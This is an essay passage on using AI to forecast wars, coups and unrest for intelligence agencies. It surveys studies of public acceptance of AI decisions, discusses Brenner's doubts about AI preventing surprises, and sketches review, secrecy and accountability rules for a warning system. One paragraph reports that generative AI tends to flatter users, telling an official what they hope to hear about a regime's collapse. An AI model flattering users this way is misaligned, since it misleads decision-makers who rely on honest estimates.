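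In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a study from Poznań University of Economics and Business, respondents accepted automation for about 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, and for 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a human. The 28-point difference reflects doubts about performance and cost. For the other 42 percent of occupations, a better and cheaper machine was not enough. Support for AI as a tool that helps human workers was between 94 and 96 percent, so the public may accept software that assists intelligence analysts much more readily than software that replaces them. But respondents were rating whole occupations, not whether a computer should estimate the chance of a war.

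Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a study that comes closer to security, though the registration contains no results. It would ask about 1,500 American adults to choose between human and AI decisions, either in weapons systems or in courts, with or without a human who can overrule the machine. After everyone had read a factual briefing, the researchers would increase the AI's advantage in steps, from 1 percent to as much as 100 percent, until the respondent accepted it. Counting the "never-switchers", who refuse at every step, would come close to directly measuring objections that survive correct information. Respondents could also give up part of a bonus to change a $100 donation to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, to test whether they meant what they said.

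Other research suggests that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In experiments, they have rated the same task as less morally acceptable when AI performs it, and have excused accidents caused by people more readily than accidents caused by machines.

 

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) argues that usefulness and ease of use, the usual explanations of why people accept a technology, do not fully explain why they accept AI. It tries to predict moral resistance from a few basic qualities of each application. In November 2022, YouGov polled Americans on the morality of using AI in courts, hiring and the military, but the technology has changed so much since then that the answers would be a poor guide to current opinion.

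None of these studies focuses on forecasts of war or unrest, so they cannot show whether people would object to software that puts the chance of a coup at 15 percent.

### Can a system trained on the past foresee a surprise?

Brenner's main argument is that AI will not end intelligence surprises. Some obstacles are practical, such as the difficulty of collecting information about North Korea. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. CIA analysts had no photographs, and because the Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles there, they concluded that it had not done so. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

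In this example, the forecast depends heavily on knowing what the data leave out. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of missiles at 20 percent, and flights would photograph any missiles nine times in ten. If the planes fly and find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If no planes fly, it should stay at 20 percent. A system that receives an empty folder of photographs without the flight records cannot tell these cases apart. A more capable model could not do so either without the records, though it might request them.

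Brenner also thinks prediction has limits in principle, because the same situation can lead to several different futures. He warns that closed-minded officials will ignore good warnings, as Israel's head of military intelligence did before Egypt crossed the Suez Canal in 1973. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, adds that generative AI tends to flatter its users. An official who hopes that a regime will collapse may get an answer that encourages that hope. A simple check is to ask separately for the chance that the regime will fall and the chance that it will survive. If the system answers 70 percent and 50 percent, the wording is influencing the answers.

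Supporters of these systems concede much of this. SCSP (2025), the think-tank that called for a joint American and British warning system, acknowledged in April 2025 that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical crises reliably, but argued that the technology was changing fast and that even a little more time to respond would be valuable. Just Security described highly accurate predictive systems as largely aspirational, and wanted AI to support analysts, not replace them. Brenner agrees that hours or days of extra warning are worth having, so the two sides disagree less than his title suggests.

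They differ more over whether probabilities mean anything in politics. Brenner writes that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". Forecasting tournaments provide evidence against this as a general rule, because rounding the forecasters' numbers made them less accurate, which would not happen if the numbers were arbitrary. But tournament questions are clearly worded and mostly about familiar kinds of event. Brenner's argument is strongest for surprises that nobody has thought to ask about, because there are no forecasts of them to score.

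He also expects competing AI systems to disagree, and thinks agreement among them would make a surprise more likely, presumably because officials would stop looking for other possibilities. Language models make similar errors, which gives this concern some support and is a reason to keep human analysts too.

### Setting the rules for a warning system

Suppose an agency's software forecasts unrest every month in 200 districts of an allied country. The agency's analysts and embassy staff need the full list, and aid groups could receive the parts they need if they agreed not to share them. Sharing the list with the ally's interior ministry is harder to justify, because the ministry could use it to send food or to arrest people. The agency could give the ministry forecasts of crop failure and food prices, which are useful for sending aid, and withhold forecasts of protest.

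The public could have a single figure for the whole country, rounded to the nearest 10 percent so that small changes would not reveal a new source. The agency would keep the exact numbers. The system would exclude forecasts about private individuals.

Checking every forecast would take too long, since 200 forecasts a month at 30 minutes each would occupy one analyst for 100 hours. The agency could have analysts review every forecast above 20 percent, every forecast that has moved by more than 5 points, and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, nobody would review a low, stable forecast that had missed a real threat. Analysts would write down their own probability before seeing the machine's. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and a record of their disagreements would show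 whether they ever question it. A named official would then sign for any action and record the evidence that justified it.

The agency would store each forecast before anyone acted on it, and later record what the government did. Reviewers could then score the forecasts that nobody acted on separately from the rest. Those forecasts would not be a fair sample, because officials tend to act on the most alarming ones. Withholding some warnings at random would give a cleaner test, but it would be indefensible if lives were at stake.

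Secrecy protects the people the forecasts are about, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system works or finding out who ignored it. The agency could publish forecasts and their scores after a year or two, and let an independent inspector see unpublished ones sooner. Some district forecasts would have to stay secret for longer, because a community that was at risk of a crackdown last year may still be at risk.
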